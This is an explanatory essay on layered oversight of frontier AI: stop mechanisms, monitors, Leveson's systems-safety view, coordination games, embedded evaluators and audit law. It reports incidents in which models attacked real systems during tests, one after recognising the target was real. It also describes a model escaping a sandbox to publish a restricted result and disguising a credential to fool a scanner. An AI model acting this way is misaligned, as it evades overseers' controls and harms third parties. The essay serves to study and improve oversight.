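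To test Control Room usefully, testers would stop randomly chosen jobs without warning, including at busy times. OpenAI claims a maximum stopping time, so a good average from a few demonstrations would not confirm it. If 300 random stops all finished within 35 seconds, the rate of late stops would probably be below 1%. Testers would also need to disable the service and check whether every engine refuses requests. Finally, they would need to start an unregistered engine and measure how long the searches take to find it.

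### Leveson's objection

Even perfect results on all those tests would not show that OpenAI's research is safe. Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who ran the 1986 experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, has long argued that safety belongs to a whole system and that nobody can certify it part by part. She argues this most fully in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011).

Leveson separates safety from reliability. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a workbench by recording how often it opens on command. Whether opening it is safe depends on what is in the pipe, what is at the other end and what the operators believe is happening. On this view, a manufacturer cannot deliver a safe valve, because the same valve can be safe in one plant and dangerous in another.

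Accidents can also happen when every part works as specified. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because sensors in the legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. Engineers knew the sensors could behave this way. The software met its written requirements, but those requirements did not include ignoring the false signal, so testing either part against its own specification would not have revealed the problem.

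A component's good record in one system can be misleading in another. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch in 1996. Its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, could not handle the new rocket's greater horizontal speed. The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way.

In Leveson's account, people and institutions are also part of the system. Operators act on what they believe a machine is doing, and that belief can be out of date. Managers under pressure to cut costs or meet deadlines gradually accept riskier ways of working. A certificate may therefore describe an arrangement that no longer exists, even if nobody has changed any component.

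Her method of analysis, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), starts from the harm that the system must prevent and considers how each control action could contribute to it. Applied to an order to stop a job, it might produce the following:

| How the control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order | The monitoring team expects a person to give it, and that person expects the monitor to |
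| The order itself causes harm | An agent stops halfway through replacing passwords and leaves a server open |
| The order comes at the wrong time | It arrives after the agent has copied the data |
| The stop ends too soon | Staff restart the job before they have closed the agent's way out |

Control Room could meet its 35-second limit in all four cases. The first case resembles what may have happened on 20 September. OpenAI made the fourth mistake in July, when it resumed testing two days after the outage.

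### What the reply concedes

A defender of modules can accept most of this, because dividing a system into modules organises the work without obliging anyone to certify each module separately. In US aviation, for instance, the regulator's approval of a component's design does not permit its installation in an aircraft, which needs separate approval.

Good divisions also make the whole easier to analyse. Ten modules have 45 connections if they all connect directly to one another, but only ten if they connect solely through a common service. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its parts are much stronger than interactions between them. An analyst can study such a system largely one part at a time, then study the interactions between parts.

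Each team can state what its module guarantees and what it assumes about the others. The stop team might guarantee that output ends within 35 seconds and assume that the stop order names the right job. The monitoring team might guarantee an alert within 15 minutes and assume that someone will act on it within another 30 minutes. Someone then has to check that another module guarantees each assumption. In this example, no module guarantees that anyone will act within those 30 minutes, and comparing the written statements reveals the gap before any agent exploits it.

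But accepting the reply means giving up much of the freedom that Baldwin and Clark promised. A team can obey every design rule and still make the system worse. If the monitoring team doubles the monitor's sensitivity, the alerts keep the same format and name the same jobs, but there may be ten times as many, and the responders may stop reading them. A company therefore has to test the whole chain after a change like this, though not after every change. A person or team that understands more than one module has to decide which changes need that test.

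The count of connections also includes only those that somebody intended. In July, the agents' message board linked work that was supposed to stay separate. No list of guarantees would have included that link, because the designers did not know it was possible. Modular design answers this part of Leveson's objection least well. The objection applies especially to AI agents because they can search for such connections, unlike a valve or a landing sensor.

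OpenAI's policy is partly in line with Leveson's position. The company says that at each stage, from research to public release, it judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. It also describes rigorous safety cases as a goal it has not reached, because each new level of ability brings "emergent complexity". Judging the protections together is the right approach on Leveson's account, but the quality of that judgement depends on evidence about how the layers work together, and a log of successful stops would provide only a small part of that evidence.

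### One service for every job

With the stop in one place, one fault can affect all the work. Failing closed handles the simplest fault, an outage, but loses research time. If Control Room were available 99.9% of the time, the engines would refuse every research request for nearly nine hours a year. An outage would also block any investigating agent that ran on the same engines, just when staff might want to know why the service had failed.

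A team that loses a week-long training run to an outage will want an override that keeps the engines running next time. An override may be reasonable, but an agent with stolen credentials could use it too, and staff may leave it on after the emergency. Reliability therefore contributes to safety, because people have less reason to bypass a service that seldom interrupts them.

Failing closed offers no protection if the service keeps running and gives the wrong answer. A bug might make it record a stop but keep granting permission. An intruder with administrator access might mark a stopped job as active. OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a different shared service in early July, so the company has reason to plan for this. It can limit the risk by keeping Control Room on machines that no research agent can reach and by having a separate program confirm that output has ended after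 each stop.

A second way to stop work would help more if it did not rely on permission checks. Staff could cut power to the machines running a job or disconnect them from the network. But if staff used Control Room's list to find those machines, both methods would miss any job not on the list, so the second method needs its own record of which machines are running which models.

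## Who has to act together for a layer to work?

OpenAI put the stop command in one service, so it didn't have to persuade every research team to build its own. Companies can't centralise most layers this way. Someone in another team has to answer the alert, a contractor has to seal off the test network, or a regulator has to read the audit. Any of them may hold back if they expect the others not to do their part.

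### The weakest-link game

Economists study this problem with the weakest-link game, in which everyone's result depends on the lowest contribution. Suppose several teams each decide whether to prepare for an emergency. Preparing costs a team 1 point. If every team prepares, each one gains 2 points, but if even one team does not, nobody gains anything. A team's net result is then:

| | Every other team prepares | At least one other team does not |
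|---|---|---|
| This team prepares | 1 | −1 |
| This team does not prepare | 0 | 0 |

If all the teams prepare, a team that stops reduces its payoff from 1 to 0. If none of them prepares, a team that starts alone reduces its payoff from 0 to −1. Both situations are stable because no team can do better by changing alone, although every team prefers the first. Since no team gains by stopping while the others prepare, good evidence that the others are ready may achieve more than a penalty for not preparing.

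In this game, a team should prepare if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all the others will. With one other team, it needs to be just over 50% sure of that team. With 14 others who decide independently, it needs to be more than 95% sure of each one.

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 people played a version of the game for ten rounds. In each round, players chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to each other, then learned the lowest number chosen in the group. Each player earned $1.30 for the round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned $0.10.

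Only 2 of the 107 players chose 1 in the first round. But one cautious player can lower the whole group's result, and people who had chosen high numbers lost money and switched to lower ones. By the tenth round, about 72% of players were choosing 1. When people played in pairs and kept the same partner, nearly all pairs settled on 7.

The players knew the rules and all wanted the same outcome, but they lacked confidence in one another. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to this "strategic uncertainty" and explains it by how players adapt from round to round.

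Later experiments found ways to restore cooperation. The economists Jordi Brandts and David Cooper let groups of four fall to low effort and then raised the reward for coordinating. Effort improved, a small increase in the reward worked as well as a large one, and most of the improvement lasted after they cut the reward again. Roberto Weber started with pairs and added players slowly, letting newcomers see how the group had played so far. Some of his groups still chose high numbers when they reached twelve players, while groups that began with twelve did not. Some economists who have reviewed the literature expect coordination failure to be the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

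Teams in a company can also talk to each other, so the 1990 result probably overstates how easily they would fail to coordinate. Weber's result is encouraging for a company that has to build its oversight gradually. One monitoring engineer and one responder can get a night-time alert working, and other teams can join once they have seen it work.

### Who may stop a run, and who must be told?

A company can sometimes reduce the need for people to act together by changing who has authority. Suppose four managers must all agree before anyone stops a run, and each has an independent 80% chance of answering and agreeing within 15 minutes. The chance of a stop in that time is about 41%, but it rises to 99.8% if any one manager can order it alone.

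The second rule also produces more mistaken stops. If each manager would wrongly stop a harmless run 2% of the time, at least one of them would wrongly stop nearly 8% of such runs. That may be acceptable if staff can resume the work an hour later, but it is harder to accept if the job loses a week of progress.

The opposite rule suits restarting. Every team with an unresolved report would have to agree, because a delay costs money while a mistake can repeat the incident. Under that rule, the people who saw the message board in May would have had a say in whether OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July.

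Anthropic had to make similar decisions later that month. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own hacking tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On Thursday 23 July, the reviewers found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and the company stopped all such tests the same day. By Friday it had identified break-ins at three real organisations. It told them and the contractor involved on Monday 27 July.

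Anthropic stopped the tests before it knew how serious the problem was, which is what a rule favouring quick stops should produce. Telling the victims took three days longer. Claude had copied credentials that only the victims could replace, and the two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. The earliest incident dated from April, so three more days added little to the delay, and Anthropic may have needed them to work out whom to call. In a faster attack, three days could matter a great deal. A developer can prepare by deciding who will contact victims and how much that person needs to know first.

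### Who should have checked the test network?

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

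| Model | How it came to attack a real system | What it did | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The invented target shared its name with a real website | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised this in all four runs but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Invented instructions mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
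| An internal research model | It could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic does not say which of the two companies should have confirmed the isolation. It lists checks on both sides that could have helped, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. It also says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its own.

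Either company can test the connection and find the fault even if the other does nothing, so checking isolation is not itself a weakest-link task. The danger is that each company relies on the other to do it. If each would make the check 90% of the time when solely responsible, but only 50% of the time when it thinks the other might do it, then sharing the job lowers the chance of a check from 90% to 75%. Naming one company is better than a vague shared duty, though a second check still helps if the named company makes its own regardless.

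The timing of the check also matters. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and only six led to the break-ins. A random sample of 1% of the records would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those six. A short program run on each machine before the tests began could have tried to contact an outside address, and would probably have exposed the open connection at once.

The same misunderstanding about the network that undermined the containment also weakened the restraint the model had learned in training. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it had been given a false reason to think it was not on it.

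Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The false instructions support that view for most of the behaviour. They excuse Opus 4.7 less, because in all four runs it kept attacking after recognising that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic itself says the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour. The research model's decision to stop is a good sign, but Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled incidents cannot show that newer models behave better.

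### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

An outside audit requires people with different employers and interests to cooperate. The auditors need a standard to judge against, access to the evidence and enough expertise to understand it, and someone must be able to act on their findings. Each of these matters more when the others are in place, so a brilliant auditor who sees only public documents can add little, and a thorough report changes nothing if the company can ignore it.

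In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and report publicly on its risks. Sam Altman quickly made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Anthropic argues that evaluators can examine information that would be commercially sensitive or useful to attackers if published, and then share their reasoned conclusions.

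Six METR employees have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. The company's other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

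The companies had wanted more control than this. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Three days later, Anthropic had apparently softened its position in some of the talks. Anthropic said the description of it seeking strict editorial control did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports.

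METR's earlier *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, shows how much a redaction can matter. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

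ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defending the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risks that worried METR. That is a serious argument, though it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. A second evaluator given the same evidence could check METR's reasoning without the details being made public.

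Access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. So even people with extensive private evidence can disagree about whether a developer has reached its own threshold. A more exact threshold would make such disagreements easier to settle, and without outside access the public might not know they exist.

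### The dispute over OpenAI's assessors

Apollo Research, one of the four assessors that OpenAI announced in November, has a narrower arrangement there than METR has at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
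| What the company can withhold | Customers' data, privileged legal information and model architecture | Information it considers infeasible or unsafe to share, or its intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work is essential. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

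Critics object most strongly to the limits on talking to staff. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Apollo must involve OpenAI before holding substantive conversations with anyone the company hasn't approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She adds that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

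Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule helps keep Apollo from publishing office rumours. But an evaluator might first hear about something like the late-May warning from a worried employee, who under these terms would need OpenAI's cooperation both to speak and to have the account published.

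Some employees may now be reluctant to try. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reproduces a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak. If they are, the programme has lost part of its value, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

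OpenAI replies that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is less patient, arguing that an investigation is not truly independent if its subject has the final say on much of what the investigators see. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

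The objection is strongest against broad claims about whether OpenAI is safe, since the company helps choose both the questions and the evidence. It is weaker against a narrow claim that an assessor can test directly. For instance, METR can set its own priorities when examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and sample the model at different stages of training. A failure it found there would be real even if OpenAI had chosen the run.

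### Who pays the auditors, and who acts on the findings?

More than a hundred people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. Its conditions include editorial control for evaluators, no payment that depends on their findings and no other significant business with the developer. The signatories also want each company to use several evaluators and to let them explain where they disagree.

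Accenture, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, fits these conditions poorly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Accenture may still do honest work, but it has more to lose from an unfavorable report than a nonprofit with its own funding. Some of OpenAI's assessors may also be closer to consultants than auditors. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

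Letting developers choose their auditors creates a problem even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer has poor safeguards, and each auditor has an independent 80% chance of noticing. A single audit would clear the developer 20% of the time. If the developer can commission five audits and publish only the best result, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one that clears it. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they begin would remove most of that advantage.

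Skilled evaluators are also scarce. The outsiders who studied the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Mother Jones quotes them admitting that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a workable way to earn a living. More money from developers would help increase the number of evaluators but make their independence harder to protect.

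Even an excellent report needs someone who can act on it. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions about frontier development. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of several large developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and the companies keep much of the control over what auditors see and which risks they study.

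The accord may still have some effect. OpenAI cites it as a reason for its new programme, and a public promise by one company can make others more confident that they will not carry the burden alone. Companies are also not in a pure weakest-link game, since an audit that prevents a break-in at Anthropic is useful even if no competitor is audited. But that audit does nothing about a dangerous system at a developer that stays outside the arrangement.

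Courts can impose consequences that a voluntary accord cannot. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, and the prospect of being sued may make a company more cautious about what it lets an auditor write down.

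### Should an audit duty come before the standards?

State legislators have taken up separate parts of the problem. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of auditors. Neither supplies everything a useful audit needs.

There is a good case for legislating such pieces early. In the weakest-link game, people hold back because they doubt that others will act, and a date in law gives them a reason to expect that others will. An evaluator can hire and train staff knowing that customers will come, and the people writing standards have a deadline. A start in 2028 leaves all of 2027 for this work. A public register of auditors' owners and clients would be useful even without an audit duty, because anyone could use it to check for conflicts of interest.

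Agreed standards could also take a long time to develop, since evaluators learn what to ask for partly by doing audits. Meanwhile the companies settle the terms by contract. Reuters saw one contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. An early law could at least forbid the worst terms.

The case against is that an audit without a standard can make people feel safer than they are. Suppose 20 of 100 developers have inadequate safeguards. Auditors with a clear standard fail 16 of those 20 and wrongly fail 4 of the 80 adequate ones. Of the 80 developers that pass, 4 are inadequate, or 5%. Without a clear standard, auditors might fail only 2 of the inadequate developers and none of the others. Of the 98 that pass, 18 are inadequate, or about 18%. That is only slightly below the 20% rate before the audit, but a customer or minister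 who sees the certificate may assume the risk is 5%.

That mistake can increase harm if customers then give the developer's agents wider access. It can also last, because companies that have bought easy audits and auditors who sell them will have reasons to resist a stricter standard.

The danger comes mainly from the certificate, so lawmakers could require audits early without asking auditors for an overall pass or fail. Auditors would instead publish what they examined, what the company withheld and where they disagreed with the company. METR's work at Anthropic already does much of this, and readers can learn from it even though nobody has agreed on what makes a developer safe.

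## In what order should the layers be built?

Developers must decide what order to build their own safeguards in, a question similar to whether an audit duty should come before the standards. They can seldom build every layer at once, and their models usually keep running while they work. Two companies can therefore end up with identical oversight but suffer very different amounts of harm along the way, depending on which layers they built first.

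### Stop mechanism or monitor?

In the chain model's example, a company starts with a poor monitor and a poor stop mechanism, which together avert 2% of the harm. Improving both raises this to 40.5%, regardless of the order. Between the two improvements, the company averts 18% if it improved the stop mechanism first, but only 4.5% if it improved the monitor first. If that period lasts a year, and the system would do 100 units of harm a year without oversight, improving the monitor first allows 13.5 more units of harm than improving the stop mechanism first.

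In general, the step that will improve by the largest factor should come first. Here that is stopping, which rises ninefold, from 0.1 to 0.9, while detection rises only 2.25-fold, from 0.4 to 0.9. If the company can already stop half of what it flags, the monitor should come first instead. Building it first then averts 22.5% in the meantime, while building the stop mechanism first still averts 18%.

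The best order also depends on how long each layer takes to build. In the original example, the better stop mechanism adds 16 points straight away and the better monitor adds 2.5, so the stop mechanism should come first unless it takes more than 6.4 times as long to build. Suppose the stop mechanism takes eight months, the monitor takes one, and the potential harm is 100 units a month. Over the nine months, building the monitor first averts 38 units (one month at 2 and eight at 4.5), while building the stop mechanism first averts 34 (eight months at 2 and one at 18).

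This rule doesn't help a company that has neither part, because each part prevents nothing until the other is in place. Such a company should start with whichever part has some other use by itself.

### When every step has to pay for itself

A builder who takes only steps whose immediate benefit exceeds their cost may never start. Suppose detection and stopping both stand at 0.1, the monitor covers half the harm, and raising either one by 0.1 costs 2 points. The first step averts only half a point more harm, so the builder declines it. Yet 16 steps would raise both to 0.9 and avert 40 more points of harm, at a total cost of 32 points.

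A step breaks even only when the other part has reached 0.4. Until then somebody has to accept a loss, and its size depends on the route:

| Steps taken | Share averted, improving both in turn | Net gain so far | Share averted, finishing the stop mechanism first | Net gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5% | −4 | 2.5% | −6 |
| 8 | 12.5% | −4 | 4.5% | −12 |
| 12 | 24.5% | 0 | 22.5% | −2 |
| 16 | 40.5% | +8 | 40.5% | +8 |

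This favors building a rough version of the whole chain before perfecting any part. The loss never exceeds 4.5 points on that route, compared with 12 on the other route, so a manager is less likely to cancel the project halfway. A rough chain also lets the company test the connections early, for example by checking that a night-time alert reaches someone who can stop the run.

Some layers are harder to build in parts, though. A night shift that runs for only half the night leaves the rest uncovered, and a rough monitor may wear out the responders with false alarms before the better one is ready.

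### Parts that work alone

Another strategy is to begin with safeguards that don't depend on other layers, such as a sandbox or a filter that blocks dangerous requests. In the earlier example, a sandbox alone prevented 90% of the harm, far more than the finished chain did.

Once the sandbox is in place, the whole chain averts only about 4 more points, so a manager who considers only the next project may decide that monitoring can wait. OpenAI made roughly this choice before July's break-in. But a developer can't keep a useful agent in a sandbox forever. Once it lets the agent out, the chain would avert about 40 points, but by then it's too late to start building it.

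### People and restrictions as stand-ins

People can do a missing layer's job for a while. A company without a reliable automatic stop might require an employee to approve each risky action. If 20 agents each make 30 requests a day and each request takes two minutes to review, the company needs 20 hours of review a day, or two to three full-time employees. This works only if the company limits the number of agents to what the reviewers can handle. Otherwise, the reviewers will start approving requests without reading them.

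Approving actions one at a time is also a poor substitute for a monitor that reads a whole session, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something no reviewer would have allowed.

Restrictions are more reliable because they don't depend on anyone's attention. If responders work only on weekdays, the company can run its riskier agents only while they are on duty. The agent that copied passwords at night would then have been running only when a responder was there to step in.

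### Holding exposure to what the weakest layer can bear

A company can also set exposure by a fixed limit on harm. Suppose full use of a system would do 100 units of harm a year without oversight, and the company will tolerate 10. With the good stop mechanism and the poor monitor, it can run the system at about 12% of full use. The completed chain raises that to only 17%. Adding the sandbox cuts the harm from full use to about 6 units a year, so the company can then run the system at full use.

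Limited use protects people well even when the safeguards are poor, but the company gives up most of the work the system could have done. It also reveals problems more slowly. If an agent misbehaves seriously in one session in 1,000, a trial of 100 sessions has about a 10% chance of showing it, compared with 95% for a trial of 3,000 sessions.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains such a rule. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold for a dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. A UK government paper on frontier AI safety describes the general practice, in which companies set their risk thresholds and safeguards in advance and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not in place. Such rules depend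 on recognising in time that a model has crossed a threshold, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed about whether one model had.

### Gradual and all-at-once reform

Economists faced the same choice when the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. Free prices do little good without private firms to respond to them, and private firms need courts and banks. That is an argument for making all the reforms at once, an approach economists call a "big bang".

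*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) compares that approach with gradual reform. In the paper's model, a government chooses the speed and order of its reforms without knowing how well they will work overall or who will gain from them. Gradual packages may be easier to start. Dewatripont and Roland find that the best order creates groups who benefit from the early reforms and therefore support the later ones.

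Gradual reform may also encourage investment. Firms often wait to see whether a reform will last, and in the model a gradual approach can make waiting less attractive. In the working-paper version, Dewatripont and Roland add that this investment may make the reforms harder to reverse.

Part of the appeal of going gradually is that a government can change its mind cheaply. A small example with invented numbers, not taken from their paper, shows how much this can be worth to a company planning two changes that pay only together:

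| | All at once | In two stages |
|---|---|---|
| The plan works | +40 | +35 |
| The plan fails and the company reverses it | −30 | −10 |

In the two-stage plan, the company loses 5 points while its system is half finished, but at that stage it learns whether the plan will work and can undo the first change, losing another 5 points. With even odds of success, the two-stage plan gains 12.5 points on average and the all-at-once plan gains 5. The two-stage plan is worth starting if its chance of success is above 22%, compared with 43% for the all-at-once plan. Doing everything at once is better only if the company is more than 80% confident that the plan will work.

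The example also shows the risk of getting stuck. Suppose the first stage goes well but a budget cut cancels the second, so the company has to retreat and loses 10 points. At even odds of success, the staged plan loses its advantage if the chance of such a cut is above one in three. If the company neither finishes nor retreats, it stays in the half-finished state and continues to suffer the losses.

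Building the layers in stages is useful only if developers can learn something about the whole system from the first stage. If they run a monitor without responders, they can learn how many alerts to expect, but not whether anyone will act on them.

In AI, the supporters gained at an early stage can work against safety. *The Role of Political Constraints in Transition Strategies* explains that both camps of reformers wanted changes that a later government could not undo. The big bang approach relied on speed to achieve this, and the gradual approach relied on building support at each stage. A developer also wants its safeguards to be hard to undo, but it wants to be able to withdraw an agent's access quickly. Releasing an agent early creates customers who depend on it, and they will support more access, not necessarily more monitoring. Support for monitoring is more likely to come from engineers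 who use the monitor's records to find bugs.

The historical evidence doesn't clearly favour gradualism. The Cato Institute, a think tank that campaigns for free markets, compared formerly communist countries more than 25 years after the Berlin Wall fell. It reports that early, rapid reformers had shorter recessions and ended with higher income per person and better scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index. But governments chose their own speed, and the rapid reformers may have had better prospects from the start. *Transition as a process of large‐scale institutional change* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1996) studies the choice of speed under conditions that include uncertainty, complementary reforms and political constraints.

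A developer can also leave a model switched off until the layers are ready. No finance minister had this option, because an economy like Poland's could not be shut down in the meantime.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026 OpenAI described following something close to the gradual approach with a model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and could work alone for very long periods. After the model passed the existing tests, OpenAI first gave it to a limited number of employees, with monitoring.

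It soon behaved in ways those tests had not covered. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical restriction, but this one kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to publish a result it had been told to share only inside the company. In another it disguised a credential so that a scanner checking its individual actions would not recognise the credential.

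OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions and built a monitor that reads the whole course of the work, not just the latest action. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to review it, so OpenAI introduced detection, investigation and stopping together, which is close to building a rough chain first. The monitor was deliberately cautious at first, and OpenAI later adjusted it to interrupt less often.

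Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. By 20 July, the company had seen no serious evasion in the several weeks since restoring access. The replay has the same hindsight problem as OpenAI's later replay of the July break-in, and the model did not always repeat its earlier misconduct when replayed.

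OpenAI sees the episode as support for releasing models in stages, since no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Limited use did reveal the failures while few people had access. But pausing the model could not reverse everything. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published result, but other researchers had already seen it and built on it. That did little damage here. Withdrawing a leaked password or a customer's records would also come too late, and the damage would be worse.

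OpenAI also did not apply the lesson to the rest of the company in time. It had restored access several weeks before 20 July, so it must have known before the Hugging Face break-in that a persistent model could escape a sandbox. It still ran its hacking tests without monitors. Limiting exposure in one programme does little good if the developer runs similar models with fewer safeguards in another.

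### The pauses of August and September

Pausing work is the crudest substitute for a missing layer. It prevents harm from that work without anyone having to detect a problem, but only while the pause lasts.

OpenAI paused work several times. After the break-in, Help Net Security reports, it paused frontier models on its research computers wherever the work could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then opened a narrower, safer route for running code and assessed each piece of work before letting it resume. Safety and alignment research got priority in moving to the secured systems. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company also paused some of the work on its next flagship model in early August.

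OpenAI separately stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks while it tested its defences and extended its monitoring. It kept the largest planned run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to test the safeguards. OpenAI thus combined several of the strategies above by keeping exposure low, bringing back one activity at a time and learning from the small runs.

In the escape of 20 September, the monitor that OpenAI had extended in August worked, but the automatic stop did not. OpenAI had in effect built the monitor first. That order is defensible under the rule about the largest factor, because some work had not been monitored at all and the monitors already existed. Once the monitors covered that work, stopping was the weak step, and OpenAI did not announce its central stop service, Control Room, until November.

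The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, and resumed training without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that OpenAI had removed many connections after July but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Its own AI testers then found weaknesses in almost all of those services that gave limited internet access. Some of the connections therefore both supported oversight and weakened containment, so a developer that adds a logging layer has to retest the sandbox afterwards.

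### Which layers carry the weight at each stage

In November OpenAI described how its reliance on different layers changes as a model moves towards release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out the stages:

| Stage | How people use the model | Layers OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and use inside sandboxes | Containment and monitoring |
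| Internal use | Employees' practical work, outside the sandbox | Alignment training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Use by individuals and organisations | Alignment training, classifiers and later investigation |

Research comes under the strictest containment partly because the models have not finished their safety training, and partly because the experiments can be larger than anything a customer runs. OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem.

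The move from research to internal use may be the riskiest step. The model loses the sandbox and gains access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. In the earlier example, the good chain leaves about 6 units of harm with the sandbox and about 60 without it. Alignment training and classifiers would have to remove nine-tenths of that harm to bring the total back to 6, and more to offset the additional damage that wider access makes possible.

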